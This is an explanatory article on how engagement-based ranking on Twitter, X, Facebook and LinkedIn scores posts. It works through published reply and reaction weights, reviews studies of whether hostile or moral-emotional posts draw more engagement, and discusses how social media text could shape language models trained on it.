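# Why engagement-driven ranking amplifies inflammatory posts, and how social media data can pass the effect to AI models

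## How feeds and language models learn from social media

Engagement-based ranking orders social media posts by how likely each user is to react to them. Platforms such as Facebook, Instagram, LinkedIn and X record when people like, reply to, repost or click on a post, or stop scrolling to look at it. The industry calls these actions engagement. Software trained on these records predicts how a given user will respond to a new post and puts the posts it rates most likely to get a reaction at the top of that user's feed. Critics argue that this gives angry and hostile posts more reach than they would otherwise get, because such posts draw replies.

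Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, also learn from social media posts, which are part of the enormous collections of human writing used to train them. If ranking changes which posts people write, see and approve of, that change may carry over into models trained on those posts.

Many platforms first ordered posts by time or some other rule. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (2024) dates the switch to predicted engagement to 2016 for Instagram and Twitter (now X) and to 2021 for Reddit. Platforms had a commercial reason to switch. Twitter kept a comparison group on the chronological feed for years, and those users saw roughly 38% fewer posts a day than users whose feeds were ranked by engagement.

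### From one post to a feed

In an invented example, a woman in a small town posts one evening, "They just voted to close our hospital, and they were laughing. That party hates people like us." One of her 300 followers, Tom, opens the app an hour later.

The platform's software first has to gather candidates, because it cannot examine every post for every user. Twitter said in 2023 that its system cut hundreds of millions of posts down to about 1,500 for each request. The hospital post easily gets into Tom's 1,500 because he follows its author, but it can reach strangers too. X (2026) explains in the notes to its published code that one model turns a user's past engagement into a list of numbers, turns each post into another list, and picks the posts whose numbers are closest to the user's. Someone who has replied to a dozen posts about hospital closures is therefore likely to be shown the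 post, even if he has never heard of the woman or her town. Filters then remove duplicates, old posts, posts the user has already seen, and posts that come from muted accounts or contain muted words.

A model then estimates, for each remaining post, the probability that Tom will take each of several actions. X lists fifteen, including liking, replying, reposting, opening the author's profile and lingering on the post. Four of the fifteen count against a post: marking it "not interested", muting the author, blocking the author and reporting the post. The model bases these estimates mainly on what Tom did before. *An Industrial-Scale Sequential Recommender for LinkedIn Feed Ranking* (Hertel, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes a LinkedIn model that takes in up to a thousand posts from a member's recent history, each paired with what the member did in response, and uses that sequence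 to predict what the member will do with new candidate posts.

A high prediction is easy to misread as a judgment of the post, because much of it reflects the viewer's habits. *Baseline and Incremental*, by the Meta engineers Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), reports that on Instagram the predicted chance of a like has a rank correlation of 0.69 with the viewer's own past rate of liking things. If Tom replies to nearly everything, a high reply probability for the hospital post may reflect his habits more than the post's content.

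The software then combines the predictions into one score for each post, typically a weighted sum, and sorts the candidates by score before making a few adjustments. X, for example, lowers the scores of further posts by an author already in the list and runs a final check for spam and gore. The hospital post appears third on Tom's screen.

Tom reads it and writes a furious reply. The platform records a reply whether he is angry at the party or at the woman for slandering it. Engineers call each showing of a post an impression, and LinkedIn uses impressions as training examples, each consisting of the post as shown and labels for the actions that did or did not follow. Most impressions lead to no action, so LinkedIn keeps only a random tenth of those without a click. A post that nobody saw has no label, so the ranker learns about people's reactions only from posts that an earlier version of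 the ranker selected for them.

Finally, the platform retrains the model on the log. LinkedIn's engineers first train their standard ranking model on three weeks of data and then update it every day; Twitter in 2023 trained its ranker continuously. By then, Tom's reply has already raised the post's reply count, which can affect predictions. Hertel and colleagues found that their model could not work out a post's popularity from a member's history, and that its predictions improved when they supplied popularity directly. The reply has also entered Tom's own history, which shapes what the software gathers for him tomorrow. Retraining is slower but affects more people, because it changes the predictions even for those who never saw the hospital post. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm* describes reach as the product of a feedback loop between users and algorithm,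 a description that fits all of these effects together.

Feed ranking keeps changing, so findings about Twitter in 2023 are good evidence about the feed at that time but somewhat weaker evidence about any feed running today. X published its core ranking and filtering code in August 2026, as Pensler reported in *Auf GitHub* for the German site ComputerBase. In October, according to Tom's Guide's *Elon Musk just changed X's algorithm*, Musk announced a ranking model that better predicts how long someone will look at a post, and a model for gathering posts that is trained to find ones people read to the end. Viewing time is a form of engagement, so X still ranks by engagement, but with a different mix of signals. Facebook infers interests from likes, comments and viewing, but Meta announced in *Your Algorithm, Your Words* (2026) that users can now also type what they want more or less of, and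 that the ranking responds within the session. Unlike viewing time, these typed requests are not engagement signals.

### More exposure than what?

Amplification is the extra exposure that a kind of post gets under one ranking compared with a stated baseline. Suppose four of the first ten posts on Tom's screen are angry. He may simply follow angry people, so that number alone doesn't show what the ranking did. If the baseline would have put two angry posts in his first ten, the ranking has doubled his exposure to them, but if it would have put five there, the ranking has reduced it.

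The usual baseline for judging an engagement-ranked feed is the reverse-chronological feed, which shows posts from the accounts a user follows, newest first. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) used it to audit Twitter in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*. For each of 806 users, they collected the first ten tweets that the engagement ranking would have shown and the ten newest tweets from followed accounts. This comparison accounts for the user's choice of whom to follow, which a correlation between anger and reposts does not. That choice can matter a good deal. Studies of YouTube found that viewers often reached extreme channels through outside links and their own subscriptions, although many people had suspected that the site's recommendations led them there step by step.

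A list of the newest posts is a convenient baseline, but it favours whoever posts most often. It also contains only posts from followed accounts, while about half of Twitter's ranked feed in 2023 came from accounts the user did not follow. A difference between the two feeds can therefore come from the wider pool of posts as well as from their order.

Milli and colleagues also raise a harder problem, which is that Tom might want the ranked feed to be angrier than the chronological one. He may prefer his friends' rants to their other posts but never have had a way to ask for them. To address this, researchers distinguish revealed preferences, meaning what people's behaviour suggests they want, from stated preferences, meaning what they say they want when asked. Engagement ranking treats Tom's reply as a revealed preference for more of the same. The audit also asked participants whether they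 wanted to see more tweets like each one they were shown.

### Several things called "inflammatory"

Inflammatory content is a loose term for posts that express or provoke anger or hostility. The hospital post shows why researchers have no single measure of it.

The woman is angry, but her readers may not be, so Milli and colleagues asked separately about the author's anger and the reader's. A supporter of the accused party might read her post and feel contempt, or not much at all. Her anger is also moral outrage, because she judges that somebody has done wrong and deserves blame. A man cursing his broken laptop is angry but not outraged in this sense.

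Toxicity is a separate concept, which most research measures with an automatic classifier trained to spot the kind of rude or abusive language that drives people out of a conversation. The hospital post could well get a low score because it contains no insults or swearing, even though a friendly exchange of insults about football between two old friends could get a high one.

Her second sentence clearly expresses out-group animosity, meaning hostility towards people on the other side of a political or social divide. A courteous essay arguing that the other party's voters are unfit to vote also expresses plenty of animosity, though it may contain no angry words. Animosity also differs from partisanship, which the Twitter audit measured separately. Readers placed each political tweet on a five-point scale from far left to far right, and its distance from the middle was the measure of partisanship.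 A dry statement of an extreme tax policy can sit at either end of that scale without expressing hostility to anybody.

If the council only postponed a decision rather than voting to close the hospital, her post is false, and no measurement of its tone will detect that. An accurate report of real cruelty can also be among the most enraging posts in the feed.

Readers who rate tweets understand context and jokes, but their own politics may affect how they rate a stranger's post. Milli and colleagues therefore put the same questions about the tweets' content to GPT-4, a language model, which was given only the text, without pictures or links. Agreement between two such different sources is reassuring, but it applies only to the qualities they rated. A ranking that spreads more anger does not necessarily spread more falsehood, and a change that removes insults may leave out-group animosity unchanged.

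### How the post gets into a language model

Some months later, a company copies the platform's public posts or pays for access to them, and the hospital post becomes a few lines in a training set. Its effect on the model depends on the stage at which the developer uses it.

A language model uses a very large set of adjustable numbers, called weights, to turn text into probabilities for the next token, which is a word or part of a word. In pre-training, the first and largest stage, software runs through a vast body of text and at each point compares the model's probabilities with the token that actually followed. It then adjusts the weights slightly to make that token more probable. If a post reads "That party hates people like us", for example, training makes "us" slightly more probable after "That party hates people like". A single post has almost no effect, but the weights pick up patterns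 that millions of posts share, which can include habits of accusation as well as grammar. Developers can later resume this process on an existing model with new text, which is called continual pre-training. Researchers can use it to test the effect of one kind of text without paying to build a model from scratch.

After pre-training, a model can continue text but is not yet a good assistant. Developers then fine-tune it on examples, usually prompts paired with the answers they want it to give. Fine-tuning works much like pre-training and changes the weights again, but it uses far less text, chosen more carefully. A social media thread already fits this format, with a post as the prompt and a reply as the answer. If a developer used the hospital thread this way without checking it, the model would be trained to imitate Tom's furious reply.

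In another stage of training, people compare or rate the language model's outputs, and the developer trains a second model, the reward model, to predict those judgements. The language model then produces many answers, the reward model scores them, and the training software adjusts the language model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. Likes and upvotes are also judgements of a sort, and they are cheap to collect. A developer who used them in place of careful ratings would train the language model towards what a platform's users applaud.

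In all of these stages the weights change, and the change persists into every later conversation until further training alters it. Text can also reach a model without any training. When somebody asks a chatbot with a search tool what is happening at the hospital, the software may fetch the woman's post and place it in the model's context, the text that the model has to work from while it composes an answer. The context also holds the developer's instructions and the conversation so far. It can change the answer a great deal, but it leaves the weights as they were: take the post out, ask again, and its influence has gone. (Unless, that is, the developer saves the conversation and trains on it later, at which point the context has become training data.)

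Some feed rankers use transformers, the type of neural network on which modern language models run. X adapted its ranker's transformer from the published code of its language model Grok-1, and LinkedIn's ranker is also a transformer. Rankers learn to predict users' actions, such as likes and replies, whereas language models in pre-training learn to predict the words in a post. A language model can't learn how many likes a post received unless the count is left in the text. Popularity can otherwise affect the model's weights only indirectly, through which posts exist, which posts a developer keeps, and which responses a developer rewards.

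### What the evidence has to establish

The claim that engagement ranking makes AI models more hostile is a chain, and each link could fail while the others hold.

For a feed to amplify hostility, people must respond more to hostile posts than to calm posts that are otherwise similar, with similar authors and audiences. The ranking must then turn that difference into exposure above the baseline, even after any penalties for predicted blocks and reports. If people who see hostile posts do well start writing more of them, ranking also changes the platform's archive of posts. Otherwise, it changes only who sees which posts.

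That last possibility matters a lot for AI. A developer who trains on a complete archive, with every post counted once, includes all the hostility that users wrote. But unless ranking changed what they wrote, it caused none of that hostility, and the model would have turned out the same if the platform had shown posts in chronological order. Otherwise, ranking can make the model more hostile only if the developer selects or rewards text by its popularity and the popular text is more hostile than the rest.

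Evidence must also show that training on hostile or popular text changes a model's output. The right test compares two copies of one model, trained on equal amounts of text that differ in hostility or popularity and in as little else as possible. Any difference must persist through the later stages, in which developers work to make the model polite, and appear in the answers users receive. For a chatbot that reads a platform live, the evidence must instead show that ranking makes the posts it fetches more hostile and that its answers change as a result. Outsiders can seldom run the training comparison on a commercial model because they lack its full training data and the means to train it twice. They use small models instead, and need separate evidence that the results apply to large ones.

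## How a ranking score turns angry replies into reach

The weighted sum that put the hospital post third on Tom's screen is simple enough to do by hand. The ranker supplies the probabilities, and the company chooses a weight for each action:

score = Σ (weight of the action × probability that this viewer takes it)

Σ means adding up the products over all the actions. Actions such as reporting a post have negative weights. The sum has no term for anger, so hostility raises a post's score only if it makes the viewer more likely to take an action with a large positive weight. Both Twitter and Facebook gave replies a large weight.

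### Two posts under Twitter's 2023 weights

Twitter published its weights along with its recommendation code in the spring of 2023. *How Twitter's Algorithm Really Works*, a reading of that code, gives 0.5 for a like and 13.5 for a reply. A like was worth half a repost, according to Messing (2023), in *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm*, which puts a repost at 1. Landian News' *Twitter Updates Recommendation Algorithm Weights Under Elon Musk's Leadership* lists −74 for negative feedback and −369 for a report. With these weights a reply counts as much as 27 likes. (Messing, writing in the week after the release, made it 27 reposts, which does not fit the other figures.)

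Suppose two posts are competing for a place in Tom's feed. In post A, a neighbour thanks the hospital's nurses. Post B is the angry post about the closure. Tom has a 5% chance of liking A and a 2% chance of liking B, but he is six times as likely to reply to B (1.2% against 0.2%). His chance of reposting is 0.8% for either. These probabilities are invented.

A: 0.5 × 0.05 + 13.5 × 0.002 + 1 × 0.008 = 0.060

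B: 0.5 × 0.02 + 13.5 × 0.012 + 1 × 0.008 = 0.180

The post Tom is less likely to like scores three times as high, and 90% of its score comes from the chance that he will reply.

Predicted reports could in principle close the gap. If Tom would never report A, B stays ahead until the predicted chance that he reports B passes 0.12 ÷ 369, or about 1 in 3,100. Even a small chance would therefore be enough, but most people who dislike a post scroll past it or argue with it, and the formula subtracts nothing for dislike that never becomes a block, a mute or a complaint. An argument could even raise B's score, because the formula counts hostile replies the same as friendly ones. Messing found a further weight of 75 for a reply that the post's author answers. If there were a 0.4% chance of Tom replying and the woman answering him, that term alone would add 0.30 to B's score, more than everything else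 in it combined.

Twitter's engineers explained in their notes to the code that they first set the weights so that each action contributed about equally to the average score, and later adjusted them to improve the platform's metrics. People reply much less often than they like, so replies need a larger weight to contribute equally. Weighting a reply 27 times as heavily as a like therefore doesn't mean Twitter thought it 27 times as valuable. For an average post, such as A in the example, replies supply a little under half of the score. But when a post draws six times as many replies, the same weight lets them supply nearly all of its score.

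The formula multiplies probabilities and does not include the number of people who have already replied. Other people's replies could still raise B's score, because the 2023 ranker used a tweet's early engagement as an input to its predictions. Messing adds that this live information outweighed the other inputs as more of it came in. So the first furious replies to the hospital post would have raised the predicted chance that Tom would also reply an hour later.

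### Facebook's points for anger

In January 2018 Mark Zuckerberg announced that Facebook's News Feed would favour "meaningful social interactions", by which he meant exchanges among friends and family rather than passive viewing of publishers' posts and videos. He said he expected people to spend less time on Facebook as a result. To rank posts this way, the company needed a numerical score for how meaningful an interaction was.

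Hagey and Horwitz (2021) described Facebook's ranking score in the Wall Street Journal's *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, using internal documents that Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager, had copied. A like earned one point, a reaction emoji or a share without added text earned five, and a comment that Facebook classed as significant earned thirty. Facebook then adjusted the points for how closely the people involved were connected. The documents also show that the company had a less public motive, which was to reverse a decline in commenting and other activity.

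Merrill and Oremus (2021), in the Washington Post's *Five Points for Anger, One for a 'Like'*, reported from the same documents that Facebook began counting each reaction emoji, including the angry face, as five likes in 2017. Some employees worried at the time that this would favour controversial posts. In 2019, the company's data scientists found that posts that drew angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation, toxicity or low-quality news. Facebook lowered the angry reaction's weight to four likes in 2018, one and a half in early 2020, and zero in September 2020. According to the documents, users then saw less misinformation and less disturbing material, and were as active as before.

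That last finding suggests that a platform can reduce anger without losing engagement, though it comes from internal summaries rather than a published experiment. The fix was also narrow, because Facebook stopped counting one emoji but still counted angry comments like any others.

There is some evidence that the 2018 change affected what people wrote as well as what they saw. Jonah Peretti, then chief executive of BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook that divisive articles were doing best under the new system. In a 2019 internal report, Facebook researchers relayed similar complaints from European political parties. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the change had shifted its posts from half negative to 80% negative. These complaints came from people who wanted better treatment, but the Polish team had little to gain from falsely saying that its own posts had become more negative.

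Facebook replied that a ranking change was not the source of the world's divisions and that partisan hostility had been growing for decades before it existed. That is a reasonable answer to the claim that Facebook caused polarisation, but it does not address the narrower claim in the documents that scoring an angry-face reaction at five points gave some posts reach they would not otherwise have had. On that point, Lars Backström, a Facebook vice-president, conceded to the Journal that people will exploit any such system in some way, and said the company had a team to find and reduce the harm.

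### X's weights in 2026

For most of the period since 2023, nobody outside X could redo the calculation for Tom with current numbers. PPC Land (2026) noted that the code X published in January 2026 listed fifteen predicted actions without their weights. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, called the code "redacted" in Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026). An update on 15 May added a small trained model that outsiders could run, but X again published the formula without the values of the weights.

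X released the values on 13 August 2026, according to Antipov's (2026) article *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* on the Russian site SecurityLab.

| Predicted action | Twitter, 2023 | X, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Repost | 1 | 1 |
| Reply | 13.5 | 5 |
| Sharing by copied link | no figure found | 20 |
| "Not interested" | −74 for negative feedback as a whole | −43.2 |
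| Muting the author | as above | −58.8 |
| Blocking the author | as above | −31.2 |
| Report | −369 | −234 |

With the August weights and the same invented probabilities, the nurses' post scores 0.043 and the hostile hospital post scores 0.078. The hostile post still scores higher, but by a factor of 1.8 rather than 3. The comparison is rough because X has replaced the model that makes the predictions, and a weight can only be interpreted together with the probabilities it multiplies.

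Many users mistakenly took the weights, 0.5 for a like and −234 for a report, to mean that one report cancelled 468 likes. On 14 August, X's engineers added a comment to the code to correct them. The weights multiply the chance that a particular viewer will act, and that chance is on average more than a thousand times lower for a report than for a like. If the average chance of a like is p, predicted likes add 0.5p to the average score, while predicted reports subtract less than 234 × p ÷ 1,000, or 0.234p, which is less than half as much.

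In Tom's case, the hospital post would stay ahead of the post about the nurses until his chance of reporting it reached about 1 in 6,700. At the average ratio of reports to likes, a post he has a 2% chance of liking would have less than a 1-in-50,000 chance of a report. He would have to be more than seven times as likely to report the hospital post as that ratio implies before it lost its lead. The other penalties could end the lead sooner, since a chance of about 1 in 1,200 that he taps "not interested" would be enough.

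X says it has removed every hand-engineered feature from the system, so engineers don't write rules about which properties of a post matter. The transformer learns from Tom's history what he replies to, including any link between hostility and his replies. It scores each post for Tom without considering the other candidates. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, an AI-assisted reading of the August code, points out that this lets X store a score and reuse it. The hospital post therefore gets the same score from the model whether the rest of Tom's feed is calm or already full of party politics. Only later adjustments take the other posts into account, including one that moves similar posts apart.

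From what X has published, an outsider can check how it combines its predictions, but not what it would predict for Tom and the hospital post. Changing a model's training data generally changes its behavior more than changing the algorithm used to train it, as the Knight First Amendment Institute observed of the 2023 release. X has not published its users' data, though it supplies synthetic data for trying out the training code. It has also withheld the systems in which Grok predicts whether a post breaks the rules, according to Kumari in *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered*.

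Mick, who reads each release with the help of Claude, reports in *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE* that X later raised the weight of a like to 0.708 and lowered the weight of "not interested" to −55.72. He also describes a label that Grok applies to posts that push people to reply. According to X, predicted replies do not count for posts with this label, but one switch is missing from the public code and Mick could not confirm that the rule is active. Such a rule would catch "Reply YES if you agree", but it might well miss the hospital post, which draws replies without asking for them.

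### Replies to posts that clash with people's values

The worked example assumes that people reply to posts they would rather not see more of. In *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) looked for that pattern among real users. The study appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in August 2026, but its data come from September and October 2024.

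The researchers recruited 715 Americans who were active on X, with quotas for ethnicity, gender and party. Each filled in a questionnaire based on Schwartz's theory of basic values, which distinguishes 19 values, including tolerance, dominance and hedonism. A browser extension collected each person's "Following" feed, which shows accounts they chose, and their "For You" feed, which X ranks. The researchers scored the posts on the same 19 values and compared the scores with the person's questionnaire answers.

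Posts from the accounts users followed reflected those users' stated values, but the more a post clashed with a user's values, the more likely X was to amplify it. The paper connects this with replies, which made up only 6.8% of interactions. In an interview for 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026), Epstein said that commenting was where the team saw meaningful misalignment between people's values and the posts they responded to. Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) makes the broader claim that users are more likely to engage with content they disagree with. Epstein's narrower claim is safer and fits the formula better. A system that treated all interactions alike would learn mostly from the other 93.2%. X seems to have learned disproportionately from replies, as it would if they carried a large weight.

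The pattern was stronger among Democrats, who saw many posts that clashed with their values and replied to them. Epstein does not claim to know why. There may have been more right-wing content on X, or Democrats may be more willing to argue with posts they disagree with. In either case, the ranker could produce the same result without treating the parties differently.

The study measured whether posts clashed with their readers' values, although most of the press coverage was about "ragebait", meaning posts designed to provoke anger to get engagement. A cheerful post about getting rich may clash with the values of someone who prizes humility without making her angry, and a vicious post about the other party may match its reader's values perfectly. Clashing values are a plausible cause of angry replies, but they do not measure hostility as Milli and colleagues' questions about anger do.

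The study was also observational. The researchers did not vary the weight on replies between groups of participants, so they cannot show that replies caused the mismatch. Some of it may come from the wider pool of posts in the "For You" feed. People presumably follow others partly because of shared values, so any feed that adds strangers would probably fit them less well. The link with replies makes this unlikely to explain the whole result, but only an experiment could measure how much of the mismatch the wider pool accounts for.

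### Whether X has fixed it

The best support for the mechanism came from Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, who was disputing the study. He responded on 18 August 2026 that its finding was "no longer true". In the same post, he said that the reply predictor had been the largest contributor to the ragebait people saw, and that X had known angry replies were leading people to see more of it. He wrote that X had given the predictor a "15x boost" for posts by friends the previous month, which had cut ragebait by roughly 90%.

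Part of this is correct. Engadget's *X's algorithm will finally prioritize replies from people you already follow* (2026) reported that Bier had announced a "small tweak" on 13 July to make people's posts more visible to their mutuals, the accounts they follow that follow them back. The August code contains a bonus that fits this description. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* found that it adds 15 to the usual reply weight of 5 for original posts by mutuals. The total of 20 is four times the usual weight, so by "15x" Bier seems to have meant "plus 15".

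The worked example shows how the bonus could help. Suppose a stranger wrote the hostile post about the hospital and a mutual of Tom's wrote the one about the nurses. X multiplies the scores of posts from accounts a user does not follow by 0.75, which gives the hostile post 0.059. The bonus raises the nurses' post from 0.043 to 0.073, enough to move it above the hostile post, whose score the bonus does not change.

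But if the angry author is also a mutual, her post's score rises to 0.258, which is 3.5 times the score of the nurses post, up from 1.8 times before the bonus. The bonus shifts exposure from strangers to friends, especially the friends whose posts Tom is most likely to answer. Whether this makes a feed less hostile depends on the user. People who quarrel mainly with strangers should see less hostility, but someone with a combative relative may see more of that relative's posts.

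Nobody appears to have tested the claim that ragebait fell by an order of magnitude. Bier's post did not say how X defined or counted ragebait, and X gave 404 Media no comment on the study. In Engadget's *Study finds X algorithm prioritizes ragebait that disproportionately impacts Democrats*, the reporter wrote that his own feed suggested otherwise, but that is only one person's impression. Repeating the 2024 study would show whether current feeds still clash with users' values, but it could not easily isolate the effect of the bonus. Social Media Today's *X Publishes AI-Powered Algorithm Code* reports that, according to Musk, the ranking had become "purely AI" driven in November 2025. On that account, X had replaced much of the system between the researchers' data collection and Bier's fix.

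### Why good predictions can still mislead

X's ranker may correctly predict that Tom will reply to the hospital post. The mistake, if there is one, is treating his reply as a sign that the post was good for him. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) examined this kind of mistake in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*. They assumed a platform that sincerely wants to benefit its users but can observe only their behaviour, and asked whether maximising engagement would benefit them.

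A user can be modelled as having two sets of preferences, one impulsive and one reflective. The impulsive preferences respond to the immediate pull of the next item, while the reflective ones weigh what the person gets from the platform against other uses of the time. When the pull is strong enough, the user carries on even if their reflective preferences favour stopping. The platform records the same behaviour whether or not the user would, on reflection, have chosen to continue.

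Suppose, in a simplified example with invented numbers, that Tom opens the app at bedtime to read five posts of local news, which are worth 12 units to him in total. He loses one unit of sleep for every post he reads. After the five he would like to stop, but with probability p he reads another post on impulse, and after each extra post the probability that he reads one more is again p. The extra posts are worth nothing to him, and on average he reads p ÷ (1 − p) of them.

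| Useful posts | p | Posts read on average | Net benefit to Tom |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.5 | 6 | +6 |
| 5 | 0.8 | 9 | +3 |
| 5 | 0.9 | 14 | −2 |
| 10, worth 24 units | 0.8 | 14 | +10 |

Across the first three rows, the platform makes its feed harder to stop reading. Engagement more than doubles, and Tom ends up worse off than if he had gone to bed. In the last row, the platform has found him more news worth reading. Engagement again reaches 14 posts, but he gains. A company that judged its feed only by the average number of posts read would see no difference between the last two rows.

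The third row is also unstable. Tom's reflective system may never control whether he reads the next post, but it influences whether he opens the app at all, and once he expects opening it to leave him worse off, he deletes it. Engagement can therefore rise through a long series of changes and then drop to zero. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan point this out because a platform running ordinary short experiments would count each step towards the collapse as an improvement.

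The model is about continuing to scroll, and applying it to replies requires the further assumption that people answer hostile posts on an impulse they would not endorse later. Some surely do. But Tom might think it over, decide that the woman has slandered a decent party, and write back because he believes somebody should. Both of his systems would then support the reply, yet he might still not want another post like hers tomorrow. The ranker's estimate of what he wants would still be wrong, because the reply weight counts every reply in a post's favor, including objections.

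## Why people answer and repost hostile posts

In the worked example, the hospital post ranked above the post about the nurses because Tom was six times as likely to reply to it. That ratio was made up, but rankers do learn such differences from real behaviour. Psychologists have tried to measure them by studying what catches people's attention, what people share, and what people learn to write after seeing which posts do well.

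### What catches attention

The website Upworthy used to test several headlines for one story by showing each to a random group of visitors and counting clicks. In 2023 Claire Robertson and colleagues analysed the archive of these tests, which holds about 105,000 headline variations, 370 million showings and 5.7 million clicks. In a headline of average length, each extra negative word raised the click rate by 2.3%, and positive words lowered it. Because visitors were assigned at random and the story stayed the same, the wording must have caused the difference. The effect was small. At the archive's average click rate, one more negative word raises the rate from about 1.54% to 1.58%.

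Negative wording can be sad without being hostile, and in the Upworthy tests, words expressing sadness raised clicks while words expressing anger had no detectable effect. The tests are therefore good evidence that gloomy wording attracts attention, but rather poor evidence that angry wording does. They also measured clicks, which are private, whereas people's friends can see what they repost.

### Which posts people pass on

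For *Emotion shapes the diffusion of moralized content in social networks* (2017), Brady, Wills and colleagues collected 563,312 tweets about gun control, same-sex marriage and climate change. They counted words from a list of moral words and a list of emotional words, and called words on both lists "moral-emotional". "Hate" is on both lists, so the hospital post ("That party hates people like us") contains at least one moral-emotional word.

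Each additional moral-emotional word was associated with about 20% more retweets, after adjusting for other factors that affect retweeting, such as whether the tweet had a picture. The effects multiply, so the model predicts 73% more retweets for a tweet with three such words than for a similar tweet with none. Words that were only moral or only emotional had smaller effects, and in tweets about gun control, neither kind had a detectable effect.

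The results vary by topic, although people often cite them as proof that outrage spreads. For climate change, each negative moral-emotional word went with 31% more retweets, and positive ones made no clear difference. For same-sex marriage, each positive word went with 92% more retweets and each negative word with 13% fewer. Many of the marriage tweets were celebrations, and people passed on that mood. Angry words went with more retweets on climate change but fewer on marriage. Sadness was the only emotion with a consistent effect, cutting retweets by 27% on average. Sad words had raised clicks at Upworthy, so people may well read sad stories that they don't care to pass on.

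Whom a post is about predicts engagement better than emotion does. Rathje, Van Bavel and van der Linden (2021), in *Out-group animosity drives engagement on social media*, examined 2,730,215 Facebook posts and tweets by American news outlets and members of Congress. They counted references to the other political side, either by its politicians' names or by labels such as "leftist" or "right-wing".

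| Each additional word of this kind | Change in shares or retweets |
|---|---|
| Refers to the other side | +67% |
| Refers to the author's own side | no reliable change |
| Negative emotion | +14% |
| Moral-emotional | +10% |
| Positive emotion | −5% |

The figure for words about the other side was 41% in posts by news outlets and 99% in posts by politicians. Each such word also more than doubled the number of angry-face reactions on Facebook.

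Counting words doesn't separate insults from neutral mentions. One of the most shared posts from the liberal outlets, with 82,886 shares, announced that President Trump had been impeached. The angry-face reactions suggest that many of the posts did express or provoke hostility, but readers can also be angry at plain news. The study measured the sharing of posts about the other side, so the conclusion that hostility gets shared is likely but goes beyond what was measured.

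Reposts and replies probably come from different people. Brady and colleagues estimated users' politics from the accounts they followed, and found that moral-emotional words raised retweets more among people on the author's own side than among opponents, at least for gun control and climate change. Epstein and colleagues, however, found people commenting on posts that clashed with their values. So the hospital post can get reposts from the woman's allies and furious replies from people like Tom, and both add to its ranking score.

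All these counts depend partly on how many people saw each post. If Twitter's ranker showed posts about the other party to more people, those posts would have gathered more retweets even if each viewer had been no more likely to retweet them. Rathje and colleagues acknowledge that their results are correlational and that they could not tell how much the platforms' algorithms contributed. The number of retweets per view would separate the two effects, but only the platforms have that data.

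### The argument over moral contagion

Brady and colleagues called their finding "moral contagion". Burton, Cruz and Hahn (2021), in *Reconsidering Evidence of Moral Contagion in Online Social Networks*, reproduced the original results from the original data, then applied the same method to six other sets of tweets, on subjects including COVID-19, the #MeToo movement and the Brexit result. Moral-emotional words predicted more sharing in only two sets, and made no difference or predicted less sharing in the other four. When Burton and colleagues added the original study's adjustments to the analysis of those two sets, each moral-emotional word still predicted 27% more sharing in tweets about the Mueller report, but only 1% more in tweets about COVID-19, which was indistinguishable from zero.

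They also tested a deliberately absurd predictor, which they called "XYZ contagion": the number of times the letters X, Y and Z appeared in each tweet. It predicted sharing in four of the six sets, and in five of the six it did so better than moral-emotional words did on their own. One plausible explanation is length, because longer tweets have room for more of every letter and more moral words, and they may be shared more for other reasons. Since the method can find an effect for letters that don't make people share a tweet, it can't show by itself that moral-emotional words do.

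Some of the failures are less damaging than they look. One of the six sets contained only tweets with more than 1,000 retweets, so it could be used to compare popular tweets with even more popular ones, but not with tweets that few people shared. Four of the six sets lacked the information needed to repeat the original adjustments.

Brady, Rathje and colleagues (2025) replied with more data in *Estimating the effect size of moral contagion in online networks*. They registered their analysis in advance, repeated the 2017 study on 849,266 new messages, and found 15% more sharing per moral-emotional word. They then pooled 27 studies from five laboratories, covering about 4.8 million messages, and found an average increase of 12% (95% confidence interval 6% to 19%). The effect also appeared when they used a language model, GPT-3.5, to identify moral and emotional messages, which addresses the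 concern that word lists misread what people mean.

This largely answers the complaint that the result doesn't replicate, since on average it does, at a little over half its original size. But pooling 27 correlations only gives a more precise correlation, which doesn't answer the XYZ objection that correlations are easy to find in this sort of data. The interval also describes the average across studies, so the effect for a new topic could easily fall outside it. *The Asymmetric Influence of Emotion in the Sharing of COVID-19 Science* looked at tweets mentioning research articles and counted emotional words of all kinds, not just moral ones. Each positive word went with 7.5% more retweets, and negative words had no detectable effect. For predicting how the hospital post will spread, the fact that it is about the other party is more useful than the fact that it contains the word "hates".

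### Does hostility cause the engagement?

An experiment can avoid most of these problems. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues recruited people to install a browser extension. For six weeks, it hid toxic posts and comments on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube from a randomly chosen group. That group spent less time on the platforms and saw fewer advertisements. *Ranking for engagement* (Germano, Gómez and Sobbrio, 2026) cites the result as evidence that platforms face a trade-off between increasing engagement and reducing harm.

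So removing toxic posts also removes some engagement. The experiment doesn't show whether the toxicity itself holds people's attention, because the extension removed whole posts. Hiding an abusive post about a hospital closure removes the news along with the abuse. To separate the two, researchers would have to show some users the original post and others a polite version, much as Upworthy did with headlines. The extension might also have missed the hospital post, which contains no insults.

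Facebook's documents recorded no loss of activity after it cut the angry reaction's weight to zero. But when the company tested demoting posts that users had rated "bad for the world", engagement fell and it chose not to adopt the change, according to New York Times reporting that Rathje and colleagues describe. These results are compatible because the first change affected only one emoji, whereas the second pushed down the posts themselves. A platform can probably remove some of the reward for anger with little loss of engagement, but demoting the posts that provoke anger reduces engagement.

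### How the most active readers reorder everyone's list

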